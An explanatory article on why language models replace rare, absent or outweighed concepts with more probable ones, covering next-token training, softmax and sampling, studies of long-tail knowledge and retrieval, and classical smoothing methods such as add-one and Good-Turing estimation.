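# Why language models replace rare or unseen concepts with probable ones

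## What a language model means by a likely continuation

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next, given the words so far. A chatbot builds its answers by picking from those probabilities one word at a time. The model learns these probabilities from a corpus, the body of text developers train it on, and every corpus has gaps. When a question concerns something the corpus lacks or mentions only a handful of times, the model still produces an answer, often about a more common thing that fits the same words. This substitution is one kind of hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or unsupported.

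One example comes from talkie, a language model trained only on English text from before 1931. A Hacker News user asked it what the future held for computers. Talkie described an office job with steady work, a comfortable livelihood and hours from ten to six. That fits the period, when a computer was a person who did calculations for a living. The user then typed "and digital computers?" Talkie replied that digital computers, unlike computers who use machines, "perform their operations by means of the fingers alone" and are found in private houses.

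The words "digital" and "computer" were both in the corpus. "Digital" is an old adjective for anything to do with fingers, and "computer" was a job title. The electronic machine they now name came later. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with no knowledge of digital computers, but it also reports that some later text got past the date filter, so the machine's absence from the corpus was intended but has not been proved.

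This is one user's report of one conversation, posted because it was funny, and not a controlled test. The user did not give the settings or the number of attempts. Another user in the same thread asked talkie the same questions and sometimes got answers about computing machines, arithmometers (mechanical calculators) and Charles Babbage, so the fingers were one of several answers the model could have produced.

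### Tokens and conditional probability

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a context and returns a probability distribution over possible next words. More precisely, the units are tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or symbols. English tokens mostly match whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be shorter. The textbook's German example, the title of a paper by Einstein, needs 27 tokens for 12 words. Because the vocabulary includes pieces of words, a model can usually spell words that never occurred in its corpus. It could assemble "transistor" from fragments, for example, but nothing in the statistics of the corpus would make those fragments likely in that order.

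The probability of a token $w$ is conditional on everything before it, and is written $P(w \mid \text{context})$. After "so long and thanks for", the textbook's illustrative model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A different context gives a different distribution, as in two examples from the talkie thread on Hacker News. One user asked for advice on "programming my computer", and the reply explained how to level an instrument marked in inches and slide its index to zero. The words "programming my" apparently made "computer" more likely to mean an instrument than a clerk. Another user described an array of electrical relays, each on or off, and mentioned George Boole's algebra of two values. The reply described a calculating machine that was possible in theory, but said it would be enormously expensive and nobody could be found to work it.

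### What training rewards

Developers fit a model to its corpus by next-token prediction. At each position in the corpus, the model receives the true preceding text and outputs a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The training program then computes the surprisal of the token that actually came next, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Surprisal is zero if that probability was 1 and rises as the probability falls. The average surprisal over the corpus is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) to reduce this loss.

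A toy case shows what this procedure favours. Suppose an old corpus contains the phrase "the computer" ten times, followed by "wrote" six times, by "added" three times and by "sat" once. If a model assigns these words the probabilities $q_{\text{wrote}}$, $q_{\text{added}}$ and $q_{\text{sat}}$, its average loss at those ten positions is

$$L = -\left(0.6 \ln q_{\text{wrote}} + 0.3 \ln q_{\text{added}} + 0.1 \ln q_{\text{sat}}\right).$$

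The probabilities have to sum to one, so raising one means lowering another. At the best trade-off, moving a sliver of probability from any word to any other gains nothing. That happens when the ratio of corpus share to model probability is the same for every word:

$$\frac{0.6}{q_{\text{wrote}}} = \frac{0.3}{q_{\text{added}}} = \frac{0.1}{q_{\text{sat}}}.$$

The only solution that sums to one is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which are the words' shares in the corpus. The word "crashed" does not appear in the formula because it never came next. Giving it any probability leaves less for the words that did come next, so the loss is lowest when its probability is zero.

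| Distribution after "the computer" | wrote | added | sat | crashed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the corpus | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.898 |
| Too much on the favourite | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.003 |
| Equal thirds | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.099 |
| A tenth kept for "crashed" | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.003 |

In this example, keeping a tenth of the probability for an unseen word raises the loss about as much as badly overrating the most likely word. A real network would not reach exactly zero. It uses the same weights in every context, so "crashed" gains a little probability from sentences about trains and carriages. Older models also moved some probability to unseen words on purpose, which is called smoothing. But the training loss at these ten positions still pushes the probability of an unseen word towards zero.

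### Likely in the corpus and true in the world

The lowest loss in the table, 0.898, is not zero, because the corpus itself varies: no model could know in advance which of the ten sentences it was in. That floor is the entropy of the corpus distribution. Anything above it measures how far the model's distribution lies from the corpus's. In symbols, with $p$ for the corpus shares,

$$L = H(p) + D(p \parallel q),$$

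where $H$ is the entropy and $D$ is the divergence between corpus and model, which is zero only when they match. The world appears nowhere in this formula.

How closely a model matches its corpus is separate from how closely the corpus matches the world. The toy model, with its probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, matches its corpus exactly. But suppose that in present-day writing "crashed" follows "the computer" four times in ten. The model gives "crashed" a probability of zero, so its loss on present-day text is infinite, and more training on the same old corpus would not change that.

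The talkie thread contains what look like errors of both sorts. When a user asked whether India would ever be free, talkie answered that it would certainly "never be free from British rule". India became independent in 1947. Nobody in the thread counted how often pre-1931 English books took each side of that question, but the reply reads like the conventional imperial opinion in them. If that was the usual view, talkie predicted its corpus well, even though the claim was false. When another user asked about the Great War, talkie described the Napoleonic Wars and said Napoleon was defeated at Austerlitz in 1806. He won there in 1805, and histories available in 1930 had this right, so talkie's answer didn't match its corpus. A larger or better-trained model could plausibly correct that mistake using the same text, but it would, if anything, give a more firmly imperial answer about India.

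The fingers example shows the same kind of error as the India example. If the corpus never mentions the machine, even a model that reproduced the corpus perfectly would have no better reading of "digital computers". It is often hard to tell from the output alone whether the model departed from its corpus or the corpus lacked the concept, so one usually has to check the corpus.

### Why some token always wins

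The network does not output probabilities directly. Its last step produces a logit for each token in the vocabulary, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total,

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{u_v}},$$

where $u_w$ is the logit of token $w$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the worked example that Jurafsky and Martin give, logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become the 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 of "so long and thanks for". In the toy corpus, logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 do the job: their exponentials are 6, 3 and 1, and dividing by ten gives the corpus shares. If "crashed" has a logit of −5, it receives about 0.0007. No finite logit gives exactly zero, so training can only push the unseen word further and further down.

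Softmax assigns probabilities that sum to one over a fixed list of tokens, however poorly all of them fit. Subtracting 20 from every logit leaves the distribution unchanged, because the same factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. So if a question about something absent from the training corpus lowered every logit equally, the probabilities would not change. If the logits moved closer together instead, the distribution would be flatter, which would be some indication that the question was unfamiliar, but the decoding step would still pick a token from it.

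The list of possible next tokens has no entry for "none of these". Chat models have a special end token, but it only stops the text. A model can come closest to declining by producing the words "I don't know", and it produces them, like any others, when they are a likely enough continuation.

### Picking from the distribution

Greedy decoding and sampling are two ways to turn a distribution into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the toy model would write "the computer wrote" every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the toy model would write "the computer sat" one time in ten. Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers of large models mostly avoid both methods in their pure form. Greedy text is generic and repetitive. Pure sampling sometimes picks odd words, because each one is improbable but there are so many of them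 that one turns up often enough to spoil the sentence.

The usual compromise is to divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 exaggerates the differences between probabilities. At 0.5, the toy probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The rare word loses about four-fifths of its probability, even though the model's estimate of the corpus was exactly right. Developers lower the temperature to keep text sensible, but this also favours whatever was common in the corpus.

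Sampling also explains why two people can get different answers from one model. Two Hacker News users each began by asking talkie why the American Civil War was fought. One reply was about whether the union of states was permanent, and the other was about whether the country should stay "half slave and half free". Greedy decoding always returns the same string for the same context, so the public version of talkie was presumably sampling. That would also explain why one user sometimes got Babbage instead of fingers.

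### Base models, post-training and "I don't know"

Training on the corpus alone produces a base model, which continues text without any particular tendency to answer. In an early failure described by Jurafsky and Martin, the prompt asked for a French translation of "The small dog", and the model continued with an English sentence in which the dog crossed the road. Later stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same loss but counting only the response tokens. Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Many developers add a stage that rewards correct answers on tasks a program can check, such as mathematics.

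All of this changes which continuations are likely, but the operation stays the same. talkie exists in both forms, and Willison (2026), in a blog note also titled *Introducing talkie*, points out that its makers meant the post-trained one for chat. So the exchange about fingers probably came from that version and reflects the makers' later training as well as the statistics of old books.

Post-training can make a model more or less likely to say "I don't know". The textbook has an example of each, adapted from a public dataset of preferences. In the first, the prompt asks what malaria is. The chosen response defines it correctly and the rejected one admits not knowing, so training on this pair makes admissions of ignorance less likely, at least for that sort of question. In the second, the prompt asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The chosen response begins "I don't really know",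 then falsely claims that Americans call all processed bottled foods smoothies. The rejected response is just "Yes". Training on this pair makes the model more likely to admit ignorance and then invent a fact. In both cases, the training signal doesn't depend on whether the model's corpus contained the answer.

### How an early token carries the rest along

Each token joins the context for the next one. The probability of a whole passage is a product,

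$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = P(w_1)\,P(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1}),$$

and every factor after the first depends on the tokens already in place, including any that were a mistake. During training the preceding text is always the real text of the corpus, an arrangement called teacher forcing, and the training program discards the model's own guesses. In use, the model has to continue from its own output, right or wrong. Markers in a chat separate the user's turns from the model's, but the text of a reply does not show which of its words were narrow choices that might have gone the other way.

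Made-up numbers show how fast this can settle a question. Suppose that 70% of the passages in a corpus that begin with "Computers" are about people and 30% are about calculating machines. In the passages about people the next word is "who" nine times in ten; in those about machines it is "who" one time in twenty. Among all passages that begin "Computers who", the share about people is then

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.05} \approx 0.98.$$

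Before the word "who", a model that copied this corpus would go on to write about machines almost a third of the time. After "who", it would do so about one time in fifty. Even if "who" was an error, within the context it is very good evidence that the text is about people, so the most likely continuations are more details about them, such as where they work, who employs them, and what they do with their hands.

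In the conversation with talkie, the context was longer than that. When the user typed "and digital computers?", it already contained the model's answer to the first question, a paragraph about salaries and office hours. The model's second reply began with the words "Computers who".

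## Absent, rare and outweighed concepts

One Hacker News user asked talkie about the Great War and got an answer about Napoleon. Another asked about digital computers and got an answer about fingers. In both replies, a more common concept replaced the one the user meant. The causes probably differ, because English books of the 1920s are full of references to the Great War, whereas nobody had yet built an electronic computer.

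A concept that a language model replaces with a more probable one may be absent, rare or outweighed. It is absent if the model had no text about it, rare if the model had too little, and outweighed if the model learned it but still gave more weight to another concept. Researchers have no settled terms for these cases. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) found no agreed definition even of "long-tail knowledge", the usual name for whatever a corpus seldom mentions.

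### A test for each gap

An absent concept appears nowhere in the corpus, even if the words that now name it do. The electronic computer is meant to be absent from talkie's corpus, and for any model, events after its last training text are absent too. To test whether a concept is absent, one has to search the corpus for what a text about it would mention, such as its parts, uses and other names, and then read the hits. Searching for the name alone is not enough, because "digital" and "computer" would both return plenty of hits in old books.

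String searches are also noisy. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn from Wikipedia, compared ways of finding passages that mention a given entity. Searching by entity labels stayed at least 97% precise as the number of passages grew, while the precision of two string search methods fell to 27% and 84%. Those figures measure false hits, but a claim that a concept is absent is more vulnerable to passages the search missed.

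A rare concept appears in the corpus, but too seldom for the model to learn it reliably. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) lists the chuck-will's-widow, a North American bird, among the least frequent concepts in several collections of captioned images. When asked for one, an image generator drew the wrong thing.

Researchers measure rarity by counting different things. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", such documents mention both Dante and Florence. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts sentences instead and accepts aliases, so "Boeing" counts as a mention of "Boeing Commercial Airplanes". *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*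 (2026) counts mentions of an entity under all its names and separately counts mentions under the name used in the question, because an entity can be common under one name and rare under another.

An outweighed concept is one the model has learned but does not use because a more frequent one fits much of the same context. Suppose a user writes that she has just moved to Paris, two hours' drive from Dallas, and asks which large river is closest. The model answers "the Seine". To test whether the right concept was outweighed, one can ask in a new conversation which large river is closest to Paris, Texas. If the model then names the Red River, it had already learned the fact.

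*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) puts this into symbols. Let $k$ be an entity and $t$ the task, here naming a river. The corpus gives each pair a prior weight,

$$\pi(k,t) = \pi(k)\,\pi(t \mid k),$$

which is the entity's share of all mentions multiplied by the share of those mentions that concern the task. A "shortcut key" is an entity whose pair has the higher weight even though the evidence in the prompt favours another. Paris in France is the shortcut key here, and Dallas is the evidence against it. The definition uses only counts and the prompt, so it still takes the isolated question to show that the model knew about the other Paris.

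### When the isolated question fails

If the model also gets the isolated question wrong, it may still have stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model has encoded from facts it can recall on request, across 13 models. Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts tested, but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models reasoned before answering, that fell to 11–12%. The paper attributes the failures partly to the popularity of the fact and the direction of the question. To show that a model never learned a fact, the test therefore needs several wordings, in both directions and with reasoning switched on.

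Another check is how highly the model ranked the right answer. For confident errors, *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) ranks the first token of the true answer among all the tokens the model could have produced. On TriviaQA, whose questions are mostly about well-known things, the median rank was 5 or 6. On PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, it was 16 for Qwen-8B and 42 for Mistral-7B. An answer ranked fifth was a serious candidate, so the error looks like outweighing. At rank 42, there is little sign that the model had learned the fact at all. The measure is rough, because many names begin with the same token and an answer can rank high by luck. It also suggests that there is no sharp line between rare and outweighed concepts.

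### No token, or nothing to name

A concept can appear often in the corpus even though the model has no way to output it. This seldom happens with ordinary words, because the model can spell them from pieces, but it can happen with single symbols. The seahorse emoji is a familiar example. People write about seahorses and about emoji, but Unicode has no seahorse emoji, so no sequence of tokens would print one. Identifying this problem requires checking the character standard and the model's vocabulary, since the corpus may contain many mentions of the concept.

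Other concepts do not exist, such as a made-up drug or treaty. A search of the corpus usually finds nothing, as it does for an absent concept, but there is no true description for the model to miss, so the only correct reply is that there is no such thing. Existence and presence in the corpus have to be checked separately, because a corpus also contains a great deal about things that do not exist, such as unicorns.

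### Errors that resemble substitution

A model that repeats a common falsehood has not necessarily replaced one concept with another. If it outputs that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the claim is still about the correct wall and the Moon, and many people have written the same thing. Talkie's answer about India is probably another example. Researchers can check this by searching the corpus for the claim, and if it appears there about the same subject, the model has copied it.

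Miscalculation is a separate problem. A model that multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 398 instead of 408 has represented the numbers and the operation correctly but made an arithmetic error. A simple test is to keep the numbers and change the story around them, for example from apples to invoices. If the error stays the same whatever the story is about, a missing concept is not the cause.

Replacing a term with a near synonym may not be an error. "Heart attack" can replace "myocardial infarction" in any ordinary statement about a patient without making it false. The test is whether the substitute makes a true statement false. Calling a chuck-will's-widow a whip-poor-will fails this test because they are different species. Calling it a nightjar passes because it is one, but the answer is vaguer, which counts as a substitution only if the question depended on the missing detail.

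### Old words and new compounds

The definitions are hardest to apply when a word has changed its meaning. A count of the word "computer" in a pre-1931 corpus measures how often people wrote about clerks who did calculations. "The Great War" is harder, because English writers before 1914 used the phrase for the wars against Napoleon, so a corpus that runs up to 1930 contains both senses. If talkie can describe the Somme when asked about it by name, then the older sense outweighed the newer one in that conversation. If it can't, it learned the later war poorly despite the many books about it, and the cause would have to be the training rather than the corpus.

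Compound concepts cause problems because they can be rare even when their parts are common. Udandarao and colleagues searched for multi-word concepts by splitting them into words and keeping the captions that contained every word. A caption about a cricket found in a bowling alley would therefore count towards "cricket bowling". They guarded against such false matches by also requiring an image-tagging program to find the concept in the picture. Image generators got cricket bowling and pizza tossing wrong, among other activities, even though pizzas themselves are common.

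An absent compound does not always lead to an error. A model can describe a purple giraffe even if its corpus never mentions one, because the meaning follows from the parts. But talkie gets "digital computer" wrong because the modern meaning does not follow from what "digital" and "computer" meant in 1930.

### Early evidence that frequency matters

Kandpal and colleagues made the first large measurement for language models. They used software to label the entities in 2.1 terabytes of training text, counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each quiz question, and compared the counts with the accuracy of models trained on those corpora. BLOOM-176B, which has 176 billion parameters (adjustable weights), correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around ten such documents in its corpus, and more than 55% of those that had ten thousand. Its accuracy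 rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents.

The counts are noisy. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. But counting the subject or the answer separately worked worse, and neither count correlated with accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. A model can thus have read a lot about both Dante and Florence without learning how they are connected.

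Two findings count against the possibility that this correlation arises simply because obscure questions are harder. People who answered with the background text in front of them did best on the obscure questions, though they were reading and the models were recalling. Retraining gives better evidence. The researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus called C4. They then drew 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that paired a question's subject with its answer (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents, and both models did badly on questions that had only ever had a few. The second model had fewer training steps and was slightly weaker overall, but that would not explain a large drop concentrated on the facts that had been common.

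The researchers discarded questions with no matching documents as probable labelling errors, so their main curve starts at rare concepts and leaves out absent ones. They also scored answers only as right or wrong, so the accuracy figures do not show what the retrained model wrote in place of the deleted facts.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) hints at what models write in place of rare facts. It introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of relationship, such as a film's director or a person's birthplace, and used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate each subject's popularity. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. Where a relationship has only a few possible answers, the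 models often gave the most common one, such as "red" when asked for a colour. Because this guess is sometimes right, accuracy on those questions overstates what the models have learned.

### How many exposures a fact needs

Counting how often a fact appears in a real corpus doesn't measure how much of it the model stored. To make storage measurable, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and so on. Each person's facts contained about 47.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Because the facts were random, a model could not get them right by guessing what was typical.

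Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and models trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1. At those rates, a model with 100 million parameters could store the details of roughly four million or two million people, respectively, not counting the bits needed for their names. The experiment measured total capacity, so it doesn't show that a fact needs 1,000 exposures. A model with spare capacity can learn a fact from fewer.

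How well a model learns a rare fact also depends on the rest of the corpus. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of junk text for every useful one, the model's capacity to store the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if those facts had 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 if they had 1,000. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. A hundred mentions may therefore be enough in a clean corpus but far too few in a messy one, so no fixed count separates rare concepts from common ones.

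Models of images follow a similar curve. Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts and counted how often each appeared in both the picture and the caption across five training sets. They then tested 34 models that classify, retrieve or generate images. Performance followed the logarithm of frequency,

$$\text{performance} \approx a + b \log_{10} n,$$

where $n$ is the number of matching examples. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 therefore buys as much improvement as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The pattern survived when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and it appeared again in a training set made entirely of synthetic pictures and captions. On a test of 290 especially rare concepts, models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, the standard test, although the larger models seemed to be closing the gap.

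### Newer models

Work on open corpora has mostly confirmed the older result. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, whose corpus is public, through six stages of training in several languages. The frequency of a fact strongly predicted whether the model recalled it, and this relation emerged early in training. *LMEnt* found that the number of passages mentioning the subject and answer together predicts accuracy better than the subject's Wikipedia page views do. It also found that between checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, both the share of facts learned and the share forgotten rose with frequency.

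A single measure of popularity is an unreliable guide to which entities are rare. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested a model on matching names to encyclopedia entries in five languages, and identified the rarest 5% of entities by each of several measures, including page views and the number of Wikipedia editions with an article. These groups overlapped by only 37% on average, so a study that uses one measure misses many entities that are rare by another. For entities with the fewest language editions, accuracy was 44% to 50%, depending on the language, compared with 76% to 86% for the whole test.

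Results are less uniform for frontier models, whose developers keep the training corpora private. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compares what a model produces about an entity with reference facts, and groups entities by how many statements the database Wikidata holds about them. Recall is the share of reference facts that the model produced, and precision is the share of the model's statements that were correct.

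| Popularity of the entity | GPT-5.4 recall | GPT-5.4 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Middle | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| High | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

DeepSeek behaves as the older studies would predict. GPT-5.4 produces fewer of the facts about obscure entities, but its statements about them are more often right. It may be producing only the safer ones. If so, rarity still reduces the model's knowledge, but this leads to omissions instead of false statements.

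*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) also found that models omit answers when asked about obscure facts for which sources document more than one answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave at least one verified answer about 98% of the time, but it gave all of them only about half the time. The best model, Kimi K3, gave all of them on 52% of questions.

These results make one early forecast look too pessimistic. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on rare facts, though their introduction gives $10^{15}$ as an example. The newer tests use different questions, so they do not refute the forecast directly. But if frontier models have encoded 95% or more of the facts tested, storage is probably no longer the main obstacle for facts of that kind.

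The clearest contrary result comes from medicine. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) asked models to assign codes from SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of clinical terms. How often the models invented a code had almost nothing to do with how common the concept was: the correlation was −0.039, which explains less than 0.2% of the variation. However, the researchers counted concepts in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, not in any model's training data. Doctors write "asthma" far more often than they write its numeric code, so a common disease can have a rare code. The result shows that a concept's frequency in clinical records is a poor predictor of invented codes, but leaves open whether the code's frequency in training data would be a better one.

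### Giving the model documents

The usual remedy is retrieval. Before the model answers, a separate program called a retriever searches a collection of documents and adds the best passages to the prompt. A passage stating that Dante was born in Florence makes "Florence" a very likely continuation, even for a model that never learned the fact. The concept remains rare in the training data, and the model's weights do not change.

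Models can answer questions about rare facts as well as common ones when they are given the right passage. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy was higher for rare facts than for common ones. Mallen and colleagues used a real retriever, which sometimes picks the wrong passage. With retrieval, a model of 2.7 billion parameters still beat unaided GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular subjects. When GPT-3 itself used retrieval, 17% of all PopQA answers changed from wrong to right and 10% changed from right to wrong. The top passage contained the answer for 88% of the questions that retrieval corrected, but for only 14% of those it made wrong. Mallen and colleagues got better results by retrieving only for subjects below a popularity threshold.

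Retrievers have trouble with rare entities too. An older method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives unusual words more weight, which suits an unusual name. Newer "dense" retrievers turn the question and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and look for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. That helps when the wording differs, but the embedding comes from a trained network, and a network trained on few examples of a name may not place it well. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, measured how often at least one of the top ten passages contained the answer to a PopQA question:

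| Retriever | Long-tail entities | Infrequent | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Contriever (dense) | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed (dense) | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| RPDR (dense, retrained) | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |

The dense retrievers do best on famous subjects, where the model needs them least. On a second set of questions, though, BM25 did about as well on long-tail entities as the best dense retrievers other than RPDR. RPDR is a version of Contriever that Zhang and colleagues trained further on questions about obscure subjects. They kept only the questions whose text another model could rebuild from the embedding, on the theory that these are the easiest to learn from. The extra training helped most with simple names that are easy to confuse, such as John X and John XIX. RPDR still did poorly on difficult spellings, and Zhang and colleagues suggest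 sending those questions to BM25.

Retrievers also miss entities for reasons other than rarity. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) sampled Wikidata entities at random and checked whether a retriever could find each one from the description of a related entity, for example a church from the article on Romanesque architecture. Contriever ranked the target among the top 50 of 800 candidates about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. This task is harder than answering a question that names the church. But a small program could use an entity's embedding to predict, before any search, whether the retriever would miss it. Adding background text about the entities at risk improved results for every retriever tested.

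A retriever can't find a concept that its collection lacks, so if the training corpus lacks it too, the concept remains unavailable to the model. In *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026), annotators sorted 1,200 failures of a system that answers questions about pictures. In 26% of them the entity was missing from the collection, and in another 12% it was there but the retriever missed it. These shares are only indicative, because the manuscript is unpolished and still contains replies to its reviewers.

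An outweighed concept is a different problem because the model has already learned the fact. In the Paris example, the model answered as if the prompt had not mentioned Dallas. A retriever that gives too little weight to "Dallas" will fetch a page about the Seine. Even the right page may not correct the answer, since Mallen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models answered from what they had learned in training instead of from the passages they were given.

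## How a model assigns probability to what it has never seen

When no retriever supplies the missing text, a model has to estimate the probability of something new from its training text. Older language models did this with explicit rules that are simple enough to work through by hand. Neural networks do it with millions of shared weights, which are much harder to inspect, so it helps to start with the rules.

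### The zero-frequency problem

Until neural networks displaced them, most language models were n-gram models. An n-gram is a run of $n$ words, so a bigram has two and a trigram has three. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it, and the obvious way to get the probability is to count:

$$P(w \mid h) = \frac{c(hw)}{c(h)},$$

where $h$ is the context, $c(h)$ is the number of times it occurs in the corpus, and $c(hw)$ is the number of times the word $w$ follows it.

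A model that relies on raw counts gives a probability of zero to any word combination missing from its training text. Jurafsky and Martin, in their chapter *N-gram Language Models*, imagine a corpus that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but not "ruby slippers". Every sentence containing that phrase would also get a probability of zero, because a sentence's probability is a product and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Chen and Goodman (1999), in *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*, point out that a speech recogniser using such a model could never transcribe such a sentence correctly, however clear the recording.

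Most entries in a table of bigram (word-pair) counts are zero. Shakespeare's works contain about 885,000 words and use 29,066 different ones, which could form 844 million bigrams. Even if he had never repeated a pair, he would have used only about 0.1% of them. Most of the rest are nonsense, but many are phrases he could have written.

Raw counts also overestimate the probability of word sequences that did occur. *Kneser-Ney Smoothing*, an appendix to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), gives figures from an earlier study by Church and Gale, who counted bigrams in 22 million words of newswire and then counted the same bigrams in another 22 million. Bigrams that occurred once in the first half occurred 0.448 times on average in the second, and those that occurred four times averaged 3.23. Bigrams missing from the first half averaged 0.000027 occurrences. That average is so small because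 it includes an enormous number of pairs that nobody would write.

### Adding one to every count

The oldest remedy, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1812, is to add one to every count, including the zeros. Suppose a small corpus mentions animals 20 times: horse 10 times, dog 5, cat 2, and heron, newt and stoat once each. Raw counts give the next mention a probability of 0.5 of being a horse and zero of being an otter.

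Adding one to every count requires a list of the animals that could occur. If the list has 100 names, the total rises from 20 to 120 and the horse's probability becomes 11/120, or about 0.09. Each of the 94 animals that never occurred in the corpus gets 1/120. Together they get 94/120, so the rule predicts that about 78% of future mentions will be of these animals, even though half the mentions so far were of horses. With a list of 1,000 names, the share for unseen animals would be 97%.

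The same thing happens with real text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a corpus of restaurant enquiries with a vocabulary of 1,446 words, "to" follows "want" 66% of the time, and adding one to every count cuts this to 26%. *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears* (Gale and Sampson, 1995) reports that on real language data, adding one gave worse estimates than raw counts for everything that had occurred, and was sometimes wrong by a factor of several thousand. Adding a smaller number, such as 0.01, takes less probability from the common words, but it still gives every unseen animal the same probability, so an otter is no more likely than an axolotl.

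### Good-Turing and the missing mass

Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a better method while breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. It first estimates the missing mass, which is the total true probability of everything that did not occur in the sample. The estimate is the singleton rate, the number of items that occurred exactly once divided by the size of the sample. Heron, newt and stoat each occur once in the 20 mentions, and no other animal does, so the estimated missing mass is 3/20, or 0.15.

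*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) gives a simple reason why this works. Each mention can be removed in turn and compared with the other 19 to see whether it would be new. A horse would not be new, because nine other horses remain, but the heron would be, because it is the only one. Three of the 20 mentions would be new in this way. Strictly, this estimates the missing mass for a sample of 19, which is on average slightly larger than for a sample of 20.

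The simplest way to make room for the 0.15 is to multiply every raw share by 0.85. The table compares the result with the other two rules:

| Animal | Mentions | Raw counts | Add one (100 names) | 0.15 set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Dog | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Cat | 2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Heron, newt, stoat (each) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| All unseen animals together | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.15 |

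The full Good-Turing method takes proportionally more from rare items than from common ones. It replaces each count $r$ with

$$r^* = (r+1)\,\frac{n_{r+1}}{n_r},$$

where $n_r$ is the number of items that occurred $r$ times. For a singleton this gives $2 \times 1/3$, or about 0.67. For the cat it gives zero, because no animal happened to occur exactly three times. Gale and Sampson avoid such absurdities by fitting a straight line through the logarithms of the $n_r$ and reading the values off that line.

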